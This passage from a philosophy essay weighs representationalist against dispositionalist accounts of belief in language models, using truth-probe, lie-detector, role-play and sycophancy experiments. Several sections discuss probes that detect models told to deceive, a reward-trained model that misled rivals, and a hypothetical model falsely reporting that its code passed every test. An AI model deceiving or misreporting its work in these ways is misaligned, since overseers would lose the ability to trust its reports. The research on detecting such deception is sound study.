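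The map would supply the content of a belief, but a high score along a truth direction doesn't yet show that the model believes that content rather than going along with it. The probes that Ying and colleagues trained on facts also gave high scores to accurate statements about Frodo, and the probes that Slocum and colleagues used gave high scores to claims that models soon abandoned.

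## When internal states and behaviour disagree

If a model's activations mark a statement as true and the model also talks and reasons as if it were true, a representationalist and a dispositionalist have little reason to disagree about whether it believes the statement. Their verdicts can differ only where the model's internal state conflicts with its dispositional profile. The most obvious candidates are cases where the model asserts a statement that a probe classifies as false, but many of these don't distinguish the two theories, because assertion is only one part of the profile.

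### Is Sting a police officer?

Early truth probes were often slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. In one example, a model gave a high probability to "yes" when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, while a probe on its activations favoured "no". Some researchers compared such cases to lying. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined how confident the model and the probe were when they disagreed.

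They used GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two models older than ChatGPT, and three sets of questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Questions | GPT2-XL | Probe on GPT2-XL | GPT-J | Probe on GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no search queries | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| Science exam questions | 76.1 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| Claims written by volunteers and paid workers online | 51.1 | 63.5 | 50.4 | 71.0 |

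Liu and colleagues used "deception" only for cases in which the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong. Such cases were common only among the claims in the last row. The models' answers to those claims were barely better than guesses, and Liu and colleagues thought a better prompt would probably have changed the results. Most other disagreements arose because the model or the probe had low confidence, or because each did better on different questions. A weighted average of the two raised accuracy on the science questions to 90.5% for GPT-J, which suggests that each captured information the other did not.

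The probes also had an advantage because they were trained on many labelled answers, while the models had been given none. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL itself on such answers, it beat the probe on two of the three sets.

If a probe doesn't clearly classify "Sting is a police officer" as true or false, a representationalist has no grounds for claiming that the model believes he isn't one. These early experiments therefore contain few cases where representationalism and dispositionalism would imply different conclusions about what the model believes.

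### Flat-earthers and phlogiston chemists

Later models follow instructions well enough that researchers can deliberately elicit confident falsehoods. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to be deceptive and to assess statements incorrectly. On simple statements, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 97% to 10%. A larger Llama model's accuracy fell from 98% to 60%, and a Mistral model's only from 96% to 92%.

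Long and colleagues suggest that the models kept the facts and changed only their answers, at a late stage. But they trained their probes to predict the answer the instructions called for. If a model always gives the opposite of the true answer, anyone who can read its answer from its activations can work out the truth, even if the activations contain no separate information about it.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, avoid this problem. They gave three models short instructions to play one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther, a phlogiston chemist or a party member from Orwell's *1984*. They asked about 100 yes-or-no questions per character, for example whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged on a film set. As a conspiracy theorist, the model said that it was. As a helpful assistant, the same model said that it wasn't. The final set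 has 8,916 responses, half true and half false.

A probe could separate these answers just by detecting which instruction came before them. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the character's instruction, as if the model had given each of them in character. A probe for truth should still score the true answer higher. These are the AUROCs of some of the probes they tried on Llama 3.3 70B, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance:

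| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own instruction | Both answers after the character's instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| The new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 |

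Many of the earlier probes partly track whether an answer follows instructions. In another test, the researchers asked for sums such as 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets, and compared "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, with the correctly formatted but false "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes usually scored the false answer higher. For the new probe, von Klinski and colleagues added training examples in which the instructions called for a false answer, so its perfect score on the bracket test is unsurprising. But its training included none of the characters, and its AUROC on them was still at least 0.9 on all three models.

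An AUROC doesn't determine a false-positive rate, which here is the share of true answers that a probe wrongly flags as false. The probe flags answers that score below a cut-off. If 2.4% of the false answers scored above every true one and the rest scored below every true one, the AUROC would be 0.976, and a cut-off just below the true answers would flag no true answers. The AUROC would be the same if 2.4% of the true answers scored below every false one and the rest scored above every false one, but any cut-off that caught a false answer would then also flag that 2.4%. The published figures are averages over the 15 characters, so one cut-off might not suit every character.

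Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did report a false-positive rate in 2025. With a cut-off that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, their probe detected 95% to 99% of deceptive ones. But they trained it using instructions to be honest or dishonest, and a probe with a low false-positive rate in ordinary chats may still have a high one in role-play. The first row of the table is for the version that von Klinski and colleagues rebuilt.

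### What the model believes about the Moon landing

A representationalist can describe the model as we would describe an actor. On this view, the model believes the Moon landing was real, because it represents the landing as real, and says otherwise because someone told it to play a conspiracy theorist.

The dispositionalist reaches the same verdict for a different reason. The instruction excuses the false assertion, much as Ana's stinginess excuses her lie about the beer. Without the instruction, the model says that the landing was real. Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's "default belief" as what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie, and they checked this by sampling five answers to each question. Their probe therefore detects a state that accompanies a disposition, and the dispositionalist can use the reading to predict the rest of the model's dispositional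 profile. For example, the model should drop the hoax claim when challenged, and should not rely on it when reasoning about other things.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested both behaviour and internal states. They had models play 15 historical characters, including Darwin, and collected false claims that the characters would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". They presented such a claim as the model's own statement and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. They then measured how far the claims had moved on a truth probe's scale, on which false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

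The results below are from Llama 3.3 70B trained in two ways. In the first, the researchers trained the model on 300 answers in the character's voice. In the second, called character training, they wrote a description of the character's outlook, trained the model to prefer answers that fitted the description, and then trained it on the character's reflections about itself.

| Training | Shift in truth score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
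|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the character's voice | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |

After the first kind of training, the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time, yet it usually abandoned the character's claims under mild pressure. The dispositionalist predicted this from the small shift in the truth score, and the representationalist would also expect it if the model never came to believe the claims.

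Character training changed the model's behaviour a great deal but its truth score much less. Sturgeon and colleagues compared it with training that makes a model give harmful answers on many subjects. That training moved the truth score of false claims about historical evils by 0.28, more than twice as far as character training did. But in tests on a wider range of subjects, the model trained to give harmful answers defended claims 56% of the time, slightly less often than the character-trained model. So a probe's score doesn't reliably show how much of the profile has changed.

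A representationalist who trusts the probe might say that the character-trained model still doesn't believe in the aether, while a dispositionalist might say that it has come a good way towards believing in it. Neither verdict is secure. The model was still instructed to play the character during these tests, and a good actor playing Darwin would also defend the aether. Researchers would have to repeat the tests without the instruction to find out whether it excuses the behaviour. The probe also doesn't clearly mark the claims as false, since they scored 0.43 after the simpler training, compared with 0.86 for true claims that the character would also have accepted.

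### When a user insists

A user who insists on a wrong answer can also get a model to assert it, but there is weaker evidence in this case that the model still represents the right answer as true. Ying and colleagues found that truth probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth barely detected when a model had dropped its own answer for the user's, while a probe trained on such cases detected it with an AUROC above 0.95. So the activations do differ when a model gives in, but ordinary truth probes don't reliably give the wrong answer a low score.

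Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues found that the inner state often changes with the answer. When they sorted the runs by final answer, each model usually represented the answer it gave more strongly. If that is typical, a model under pressure is more like a person persuaded for the length of a conversation than one who agrees out of politeness, and the two theories would not conflict about what it believes.

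### A state that never shows

All these models show in other contexts what they hide while playing a role. The theories conflict only if a model has an internal state that never shows in its behaviour. Suppose a model's activations mark "the town has eight bridges" as true, but no prompt, task or chain of reasoning ever gets the model to act on this. It always says there are twelve bridges, plans routes over twelve and budgets for repairing twelve.

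If nothing else in the model uses the state, neither theory counts it as a belief. Representationalists require a belief to be available for inference and action, and an idle state isn't. Some of the truth directions researchers have found may be idle. Ying and colleagues steered a model along a direction that classified every type of truth well, and its answers got slightly worse. They suggest that the direction may play no part in making answers truthful.

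Suppose instead that the state does take part in inference. Given that each bridge costs a million dollars to repair, the model forms a representation of eight million dollars in its activations but outputs "twelve million". Many representationalists would say that the model believes there are eight bridges, and that something keeps the belief from reaching its output. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would also ask whether the state obeys their laws of belief.

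Belief* includes only cognitive dispositions that one can define through behaviour, and the disposition to draw this conclusion never makes any output more likely. By that standard, the model believes* that there are twelve bridges and doesn't believe* that there are eight, so the two theories conflict here. A dispositionalist could still say that, by drawing the conclusion, the model matches a small part of the profile for believing that there are eight.

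The dispositionalist has one way to avoid the conflict, which is to argue that the disposition is present but masked. A wine glass in thick packing is still fragile, even though the packing keeps it from breaking when someone drops it. Philosophers say that the packing masks the glass's fragility. Similarly, if one part of the network stops "eight" from reaching the output, and the model outputs "eight" as soon as researchers switch that part off, the dispositionalist could say that the model was disposed to output "eight" all along.

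But this reply creates a problem for the superficialist. Enough changes to a model's network could make it say anything, so she needs to distinguish changes that remove an obstacle from changes that give the model a new disposition. To do that, she has to examine how the network works, which a superficial account was supposed to make unnecessary. I therefore expect a consistent superficialist to accept that the model doesn't believe there are eight bridges, even if that sounds odd to someone watching its activations.

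Nobody has found a model like this. The nearest case is the reward-trained model in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that always misled rivals, though a probe could still recover the true answer. But it told allies the truth at least 99.8% of the time, so it was still disposed to give them the right answer. The prompt also stated the answer, so the probe may have only picked up a copy of it. No tested model deceived reliably when it had to infer the answer.

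It would also be hard to establish that an internal state never shows in behaviour. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a model can base its reply on anything in its prompt, so no prompt is guaranteed to reveal what it "really" thinks. Even if a thousand prompts failed to reveal the state, another might succeed.

### A profile without a state

In 1981, Ned Block imagined the reverse case, a machine that can hold any sensible conversation of a certain length because its programmers have stored them all. At each turn, it looks up the conversation so far and prints the next line. No real computer could store that many conversations, but Block's machine would consistently say that Paris is the capital of France and give a tourist suitable advice, without any state that represents Paris as the capital and contributes to all those answers.

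A representationalist would say that the machine has no belief about Paris, and Block thought it had no intelligence. A dispositionalist who looks only at the machine's conversation would have to say that it believes* Paris is the capital. She could still deny that it believes this in the full sense, because it presumably has no experiences.

Language models aren't lookup tables, and a probe's failure to find a state doesn't show that the state is absent. Liu and colleagues found many questions that a model answered confidently and correctly while the probe was unsure. They used only simple linear probes. Because combining the probes with the models' answers succeeded, they inferred that the models encode some information in a form such probes can't read. A representationalist can therefore wait for better probes before concluding that a state is absent. A dispositionalist doesn't need better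 probes, but does need evidence that a model's answers fit together well enough to count as a dispositional profile.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, provide some of that evidence from behaviour alone. They asked whether a single degree of belief, inferred from some of a model's answers about a case, predicts its other answers about that case.

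They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown is whether a particular player is one. In the third, it reads about a social science experiment, and the unknown is which of two conditions produced the higher average result.

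For each case, the model answered 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, as one of five ranges, or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision. One simply asked, for example, whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 set four different cut-offs, each in three ways. A cut-off of 20% could appear as:

- an instruction to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%;
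- a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise;
- a statement that missing a sick patient is four times as costly as screening a healthy one.

These are equivalent. If the probability of disease is p, the bet's average gain is 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1, which is positive when p is above 0.2.

Smolin and Wilder then fitted a latent-variable model. A latent variable is a quantity that researchers can't observe but infer from its effects, as a teacher infers a student's ability from her marks on several tests. Here it is a number z between 0 and 1 for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief that the event is true. They assume that the number the model reports scatters around z, and that its decisions follow this rule:

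odds of answering yes = A × (z / (1 − z))ᵇ

A and b are positive numbers that they estimate separately for each prompt. A and b together set the cut-off, and b also sets how sharply the answers change around it. Suppose A is 64 and b is 3. If z is 0.2, then z / (1 − z) is 1/4, and the odds of a yes are 64 × (1/4)³ = 1, so the model says yes half the time. If z is 0.1, it says yes about 8% of the time, and if z is 0.5, about 98% of the time. The rule allows for some randomness, but a higher degree of belief must always make yes more likely. The rule also treats the 16 answers as independent once z is fixed, so z has to account for any correlation among them.

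The researchers estimated A and b on some cases and tested the predictions on others. For each test case, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers. For the more capable of the nine models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Using two latent numbers instead of one, or a more flexible rule, made no noticeable difference.

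Predictions for the best models also remained accurate when the researchers fitted the rule to two of the three ways of stating the cut-off and tested it on the third. The same was true when they fitted it to two of the three domains and tested it on the other. This is stronger evidence of a coherent profile, because a rule that only fitted the quirks of particular prompts couldn't have passed these tests. Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. Their answers still rose and fell with z, but they didn't apply the cut-offs consistently.

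For the best models, the reported probability alone achieved over 90% of the predictive success of all the other answers combined. But a model may not have one fixed degree of belief about each case. When two of the models wrote several pieces of reasoning about the same case and then gave several probabilities after each, about half of the variation in those probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. So some of what z measures is specific to a particular conversation rather than to the model in general.

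### Checking a probe against the profile

Researchers could record a model's activations on the kidney cases and train a probe to predict the estimate of z, rather than the usual labels of true and false, which needn't match the model's own view. They could then test whether the probe predicts the model's decisions on new cases. Where the probe gives 0.9 and the model's answers give 0.2, they could check which figure better predicts its answer to a further prompt. They could also steer the model by changing its activations. If this raises the probe's reading from 0.1 to 0.5, the model should start to accept the bet that pays 4 points, recommend screening at a cut-off of 20% and report a higher probability. If only the reported probability changes, steering has probably affected little more than how the model talks.

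This would test probes but not either theory of belief. A representationalist expects one number to predict the 16 answers if one representation contributes to all of them, and a dispositionalist expects the same if the model's dispositions are coherent. Smolin and Wilder infer z entirely from outputs, so finding a good z doesn't show that any single state in the model corresponds to it. They explicitly leave open whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state.

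Smolin and Wilder mention interpretationism, a relative of dispositionalism on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. For an interpretationist, their results are direct evidence that capable models have beliefs. But they acknowledge that someone who rejects interpretationism can accept every prediction and still deny that the models believe anything.

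Their prompts also cover only a small part of a profile. In each one, the model has to make a single judgement or decision about an uncertain yes-or-no matter, and it is never told to hide its view. Adding a prompt with that instruction would connect their method to the experiments on role-play. If a model reports a 5% chance of disease because someone told it to reassure the patient, while its other answers imply 60%, a good probe should read near 60%.

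## Whether inner structure is the belief or what underlies it

Suppose the first three premises are true of some language model. It has a state that tracks truth, it acts on that state, and the state has the structure that representationalists expect of a belief. According to the fourth premise, if such a state explains the model's belief-like behaviour, then the belief is that state and not the dispositions. Experiments can show that the state explains the behaviour, but the argument also needs the principle that whatever explains belief-like behaviour is the belief, which experiments can't establish.

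### Accepting what successful explanations posit

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum offer such a principle in *Against dispositionalism*. They say that for anything within the scope of natural science, we should accept "the metaphysics determined by the posits that figure in successful explanations". A posit is something that scientists propose exists in order to explain what people observe. Physicists explained why heated gases expand by positing moving molecules, and we now accept that a gas's temperature is a matter of how energetically its molecules move. By this principle, if representations best explain what beliefs do, then beliefs are representations.

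Without some restriction, the principle has false consequences. The best explanation of why a wine glass breaks describes its rigid network of atoms, so the principle implies that fragility is that network. But an eggshell is also fragile, and it has a different structure.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept a consequence of this kind for personality traits. In a note, they say that a fuller theory of traits might find mental structures that cause people's behaviour, and would then reduce traits to those structures, just as they reduce beliefs to relations to representations. Schwitzgebel uses traits to argue the opposite. He says that even if researchers found the neural structure that produces extraversion in humans, extraversion would still consist in acting and reacting as extraverts do. His argument is stronger, because if two extraverts were equally sociable in every situation and a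 scan showed that one of them had an unusual brain structure in place of the typical one, it would be strange to tell that person that he isn't an extravert.

A representationalist could reply that belief is more like temperature than like extraversion. The card-sorting experiment supports this view, because the way people represent their task explains why some of them are slow. But successful explanations can cite dispositions too. Smolin and Wilder predicted a model's decisions from a number inferred from its other answers, without examining its activations. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would answer that such predictions don't describe the mechanism, the concrete parts that interact to produce an effect.

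Good explanations don't always describe a mechanism. Schwitzgebel points out that a glass may break because it was fragile, and that a curve may get steeper because its equation is exponential. In *Two-Layer Metaphysics* (2024), he uses evolution as a scientific example. In its most general form, the theory requires only that organisms inherit traits and that some traits lead to more offspring than others. Life on Earth inherits traits through genes. Biologists need genes to explain a great deal, but organisms that passed on traits another way could also evolve.

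The principle therefore supports the fourth premise only if we should follow the posits of mechanical explanations in particular, and a dispositionalist has no reason to grant that. If posits have to contribute to successful explanations, she can also use the principle against representationalists, who posited a division between core and tacit beliefs that hasn't yet done so. According to *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, philosophers discussed this division from the late 1970s to the early 1990s, but the discussion faded without proving fruitful.

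### Two questions about one belief

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum acknowledge that if a dispositionalist names mental representations as the ground of the dispositions she identifies with belief, the debate "would start to look verbal". They think it isn't merely verbal, because a dispositionalist can use representations to explain low-level processes, such as early vision, but not the central features of belief.

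Schwitzgebel wrote *Two-Layer Metaphysics* partly to reject this restriction. He distinguishes what makes it correct to say that someone believes P from the structures that enable that person to believe it. Philosophers call these the role and the realiser. For example, anything that catches mice in the right way is a mousetrap, whether it uses a spring or glue. Dispositionalism describes the role, and cognitive scientists can look for the realiser anywhere in the mind. Schwitzgebel reports that he and Mandelbaum have agreed in conversation that this partly reconciles their views.

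The two sides still disagree if the representationalist says that nothing without the right structure can have beliefs. Schwitzgebel objects by returning to Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer. Rudolfo tells clients that taxes are due on April 15 and feels anxious when one of them might miss the deadline. If he hears that someone filed on April 1, he concludes that the person was on time. Schwitzgebel argues that if we don't need to dissect Rudolfo to find out whether he believes that taxes are due on April 15, then having the dispositions is enough, and the requirement about structure adds nothing. If we do need to dissect him, then we don't yet know whether he believes it, which conflicts with how people use the word "believe".

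The representationalist can reply that Rudolfo's behaviour may be excellent evidence that he has representations, so we can know what he believes without dissecting him. Similarly, people know that a watch has a mechanism without opening it, because nothing else is likely to keep time so well. But she still has to say whether he would have those beliefs if someone dissected him and found nothing like a representation. If she says he would, she is a dispositionalist; otherwise, she disagrees with Schwitzgebel about a case that may never arise.

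Language models provide a milder version of the case. One model can have a fact in its weights, while another, like the one Sutradhar and Roger trained, takes it from a tag in the prompt and reasons from it nearly as often. Few people would say that only one of the two could have the belief* just because of where the information was. The model with the tag did give up its fact more easily when a user objected, but that is a difference in dispositions, which a dispositionalist would take into account.

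One way to find out whether a dispute is verbal is to stop using the disputed word. Without the word "belief", both sides can agree about Rudolfo's dispositional profile and about what a scan of him shows. They would still disagree about whether human minds store separate, sentence-like representations, which is an empirical question. They might also disagree about whether psychologists should classify creatures by their dispositions or by their mechanisms, and the fourth premise depends mostly on that second question.

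### Three replies to a seminar

In 2016, Block and Mandelbaum invited Schwitzgebel to their graduate seminar at New York University. He took some of the objections he heard there to be that, according to the best cognitive science, the mind uses representations, so anyone who wants a scientific theory of belief should be a representationalist. He later offered three replies.

Schwitzgebel's implementational response is that dispositionalism and representationalism can be "happily married". Perhaps people have the dispositional profile of a believer only because they have the right representations, and perhaps anyone with those representations has the profile. The views would then diverge only in marginal or imaginary cases. Schwitzgebel thinks dispositionalists can give this response, but that it concedes too much to representationalism.

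His messiness response concerns what content the representations would have. He believed that his daughter was at school, that she was at JFK Elementary and that she was in Ms. Salinas's class, and he asked which of these he had stored if he had stored only one. He also observed that psychologists keep changing their minds about how many memory systems people have and whether later processing influences early vision. He thought it premature to tie belief to a particular architecture while that continues.

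In his what-we-care-about response, he argues that philosophers want a theory of belief in order to predict and explain behaviour and experience, and that the theory should therefore treat the patterns in these as primary and the architecture as secondary.

Researchers could refute the messiness response more directly than the others, by finding that the architecture is tidy. In his 2022 post *dispositionalism vs representationalism*, Schwitzgebel said that storing and retrieving simple sentences was probably a cartoon of something far more complicated, and he compared the mind to the "almost uninterpretable" architectures of deep learning systems. Researchers have since interpreted parts of such systems. They have found a state for "Texas" or "spider" at an intermediate step of a model's reasoning and replaced it with another, with the expected results. Deep learning is therefore no longer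 a good example of an architecture in which nobody can find representations, though it is still a fairly good example of one in which nobody can find a separate representation for each belief.

### How literally to take "stored"

In the same post, Schwitzgebel considers what it means to store a representation with the content "there's beer in the fridge". That sentence isn't literally written anywhere in the brain. A complicated process spread over many neurons might count as storing it, but then we need a criterion for when such a process counts.

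Schwitzgebel thinks the representationalist faces a dilemma about what it takes to store a representation. She could say that a system stores the representation that there is beer in the fridge whenever it has the dispositional profile of someone who believes this. In that case, he says, she is a dispositionalist who uses misleading language. Or she could specify what architecture the system must have. The more specific she is, the more likely she is to be wrong, and the less her claim has to do with why people usually ask what someone believes.

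This is an effective objection to both extremes, but a representationalist can take a position between them. Consider Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every reply in a vast table. On the most liberal notion of storage, the machine represents Paris as the capital of France because it always talks as if it did. A representationalist can deny this by requiring that one state, or a few connected ones, contribute to many different answers. This condition excludes the table but doesn't require sentences in the head, and researchers can test whether a system meets it. Replacing France with China in Claude's activations was such a test, since that one change altered four different answers, which one change to a table of separate replies would not do.

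The middle course makes the fourth premise harder to defend. A state that contributes to many answers may be more like a map than a set of separate sentences. The representationalist could then say that believing P consists in having an overall picture of the world on which P is true. This is a respectable theory, and it still identifies belief with something that underlies the dispositional profile. But she could no longer identify any one of the states researchers have found with the belief that Paris is the capital of France.

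### Who gets the word "belief"

If both sides can agree about the structure and still disagree about the word "belief", they can reasonably ask which use of the word is better. Schwitzgebel defends a way of answering such questions in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (2021) and sets out the reasoning in detail in a draft (2017).

The facts sometimes leave us a choice about how to classify things. You are a person and a coffee mug isn't, but the facts don't settle whether a fetus or an imaginary conscious robot is a person. How we classify such cases partly expresses what we think matters. Schwitzgebel argues that since belief is one of the most important concepts in philosophy, we should reserve the word for the most important thing it could plausibly name. He thinks this is a person's overall pattern of action and reaction.

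Schwitzgebel's main example is Daniel, a graduate student who sincerely insists that low-paid workers deserve as much respect as well-paid professionals. He tips generously, but he defers without thinking to doctors, engineers and professors, and not to people who serve food. At a diner, he corners a man clearing tables and tells him that his work is just as valuable as writing philosophy, and both of them sense that something is wrong. Schwitzgebel argues that saying Daniel simply believes what he says implies that his sincere words count for more than how he lives, narrows what philosophers study, and encourages people to judge their own beliefs by their finest opinions. Schwitzgebel would say that Daniel judges that the workers deserve equal respect but is in between believing it and not believing it.

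Schwitzgebel acknowledges that this has a drawback, because we use belief reports both to convey what a person would say and to predict what she will do. Someone who believes that class starts at two will say so, and she will also turn up at two if she wants to attend. But what Daniel says is a poor guide to what he does, and what a language model says while playing a conspiracy theorist is a poor guide to what it says and does elsewhere.

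Daniel's case counts against intellectualism, the view that sincerely endorsing a claim is enough, or nearly enough, for believing it, but it doesn't count against representationalism. Schwitzgebel lists Fodor among the philosophers who give action at least as much weight as assertion, and he hopes representationalists can adapt his arguments to their own views. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could easily do so by saying Daniel stores contradictory representations in separate fragments.

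Schwitzgebel used the argument against representationalists in the comments under his 2022 post. He was glad that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum study cognitive architecture, but wished that they "wouldn't call it 'belief'", because most philosophers who use the word care more about the dispositional profile. One commenter suggested keeping two terms, "attitudes of belief" for the profile and "cognitive states of belief" for the architecture, and Schwitzgebel more or less agreed.

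The 2017 draft allows exceptions for people with a compelling practical reason to use the word "belief" differently. Developers' reasons for monitoring language models are consistent with Schwitzgebel's account of why belief matters, although they may seem to justify an exception. Suppose a model reports that the code it wrote passed every test, but a probe on its activations marks "the code passed every test" as false. The developers would want to know about that state because the code will probably fail and the model may mislead them again. They would lose interest in the state if it could never affect what the model does.

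A stronger objection is that words often name causes even when people care mainly about effects. Someone with influenza cares about her fever and cough, but doctors use "influenza" for infection with a certain virus, and a patient with the same symptoms and a different virus doesn't have influenza. This usage is practical because identifying the virus helps doctors predict who else is at risk and which drugs will work. If identifying inner states were as helpful for predicting and changing what believers do, practical considerations would favour using "belief" for those states. So Schwitzgebel's argument depends partly on his expectation that the architecture is messy.

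### The discovery that would change the argument

Schwitzgebel has come close to saying this himself. In 2016 he promised to abandon dispositionalism if researchers could ever point to "this architectural structure, this one" as what people have when they hold a particular belief, such as that their daughter is at school.

Schwitzgebel's concession in 2022 was more guarded. He wrote under his post that if Mandelbaum were completely right about the architecture, this would create "a new reference magnet for 'belief'". A reference magnet is a natural division so clear that a word comes to refer to it. The word "gold", for example, refers to the element that makes up nearly all the standard samples, so pyrite was never gold, though people have long mistaken it for gold because it is yellow and shiny. Schwitzgebel thought such a discovery would weaken his argument about the word "belief" but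 might not destroy it.

The guarded version fits the rest of Schwitzgebel's theory better. Even if everyone on Earth who believed that their daughter was at school shared one structure, Rudolfo might believe the same about his own daughter without having that structure. By Schwitzgebel's reasoning about aliens, Rudolfo's belief should still count as a belief, so Schwitzgebel concedes more in his 2016 promise than his position requires.

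A word needn't pick out a single underlying structure the way "gold" does. "Jade" turned out to cover two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and people kept calling both jade. If researchers found a single structure in humans and a different one in language models, "belief" might likewise cover both, and then neither structure would be what belief is. A discovery about language models therefore can't establish the fourth premise unless it also matches what goes on in people, at least at some level of description. If the match is only that both have "some state that represents P and plays the right role", the representationalist has moved towards the liberal end of Schwitzgebel's dilemma.

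No result so far meets the 2016 condition, which requires a structure that belongs to one particular belief, is present when a believer has that belief and absent when it doesn't, and is shared by different believers. A truth direction doesn't belong to one particular belief, because it is the same for "there are eight planets" and "Rome is in Italy". The states for "spider" and "Texas" have specific contents, but they represent things rather than claims that can be believed, such as that a spider has eight legs. Experiments that edit or implant a fact have not revealed a separate structure for that fact.

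### How much a discovery should count

A calculation with invented numbers shows why finding some ground, meaning a structure that underlies the model's dispositions, does little to support either theory, and how finding a tidier one would affect them. It concerns a language model that both sides agree has beliefs, and it divides 120 points of confidence equally between representationalism and dispositionalism. Most of dispositionalism's 60 points go to a messy ground, because dispositionalists don't expect any particular structure and many of the possible structures are messy.

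| View of the model's beliefs | Points | Chance of finding some ground | Chance of finding clean, separate, content-specific states |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are separate inner representations | 60 | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| They are dispositions, and separate representations are their ground | 10 | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| They are dispositions, and their ground is messier | 50 | 0.96 | 0 |

The last column gives 0.6 because researchers might miss separate states that exist, and 0 because the example assumes they never report separate states that don't exist.

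We update on a discovery by multiplying each view's points by the probability of the discovery under that view, then comparing the results. If researchers find only that some inner state grounds the model's belief-like behaviour, the points become 59.4, 9.9 and 48, which add up to 117.3. Representationalism's share rises only from 50% to 59.4/117.3, or 50.6%, because everyone already expected the behaviour to have some basis inside the model.

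Suppose researchers find a clean, separate state for each belief. The points become 36, 6 and 0, and representationalism's share rises to 36/42, or 86%. If they look and find none, the points become 24, 4 and 50, and its share falls to 31%. If they had better instruments that would detect separate states 90% of the time if they existed, finding none would reduce its share to 11%.

The results about concepts such as "spider" fall somewhere in between. A messy ground for beliefs might well contain tidy concepts, though a representationalist has more reason to expect them. If the probability of this finding were 0.8 on the first two views and 0.6 on the third, the points would be 48, 8 and 30, and representationalism would have 56% of the total.

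The figures depend on the starting numbers, but the discovery of separate states leaves the odds between the first view and the second unchanged whatever those numbers are. The odds were 60 to 10 before the discovery and 36 to 6 after it, which is the same ratio, because the discovery was equally likely on both views. Representationalism gains because the discovery eliminates the dispositionalists who expected a mess. The remaining dispositionalist accepts every representation that researchers have found but says that these representations are the ground of the belief, not the belief itself. Only an argument about what "belief" should mean, or about cases like Rudolfo's, could count against her.

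### Requiring both

Some philosophers avoid choosing between structure and dispositions. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Levinstein say that nearly every theory explains belief through some combination of inner representations and dispositions to act, and they look for both in language models.

Goldstein and Levinstein test for representations with five conditions, taken from different theories, and argue that language models satisfy all five. The inner states should carry information about the world, help cause what the system does, and support reasoning of a familiar kind. Their structure should mirror what they represent, as a model's states for colours might be related to one another in the way the colours are. And some process of selection, such as training, should have given them the function of carrying that information.

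They are less sure about dispositions to act, mainly because a small change in a prompt can change what a model does. They suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent, so that the one playing chess wants to win and the one writing a poem has no interest in chess. Or perhaps the model has a stable underlying aim, such as pleasing the user, and what it says differs from what it believes. The first reply makes beliefs last only as long as a conversation. The second needs independent evidence of what the model believes, because otherwise it could be used to explain away any inconsistency.

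Programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks, such as writing and testing software, provide better evidence of stable dispositions. They break a goal into steps and try something else when a step fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that users set these goals and that each session starts without memories of earlier ones. They conclude that the question is still open.

Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss Grace Helton's argument that a believer must be able to change her belief in response to strong evidence against it. If Helton is right, a recording of a model's activations at a single moment couldn't show that a state is a belief, because it wouldn't show how the model would respond to contrary evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models learn from their prompts, even though their weights stay fixed. This reply defends the claim that models have beliefs by appealing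 to a disposition.

If belief requires both a representation and the dispositions, pure dispositionalism is false. The fourth premise is also false, because the inner state is only part of the belief. This position is closer to ordinary representationalism than it looks, because representationalists already require the inner state to play the right role, and most of that role consists in what the state would do in various circumstances. The position differs from dispositionalism mainly in what it implies about things like Block's machine, which have the dispositions without the representations.

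Chalmers wants researchers to interpret both the mechanisms and the behaviour of AI systems in terms of attitudes such as belief. Much of that work could proceed without settling whether the attitude is the mechanism. A representationalist could use his proposed thought log as a list of a system's inner states, and a dispositionalist could use it as a summary of what the system is likely to do.

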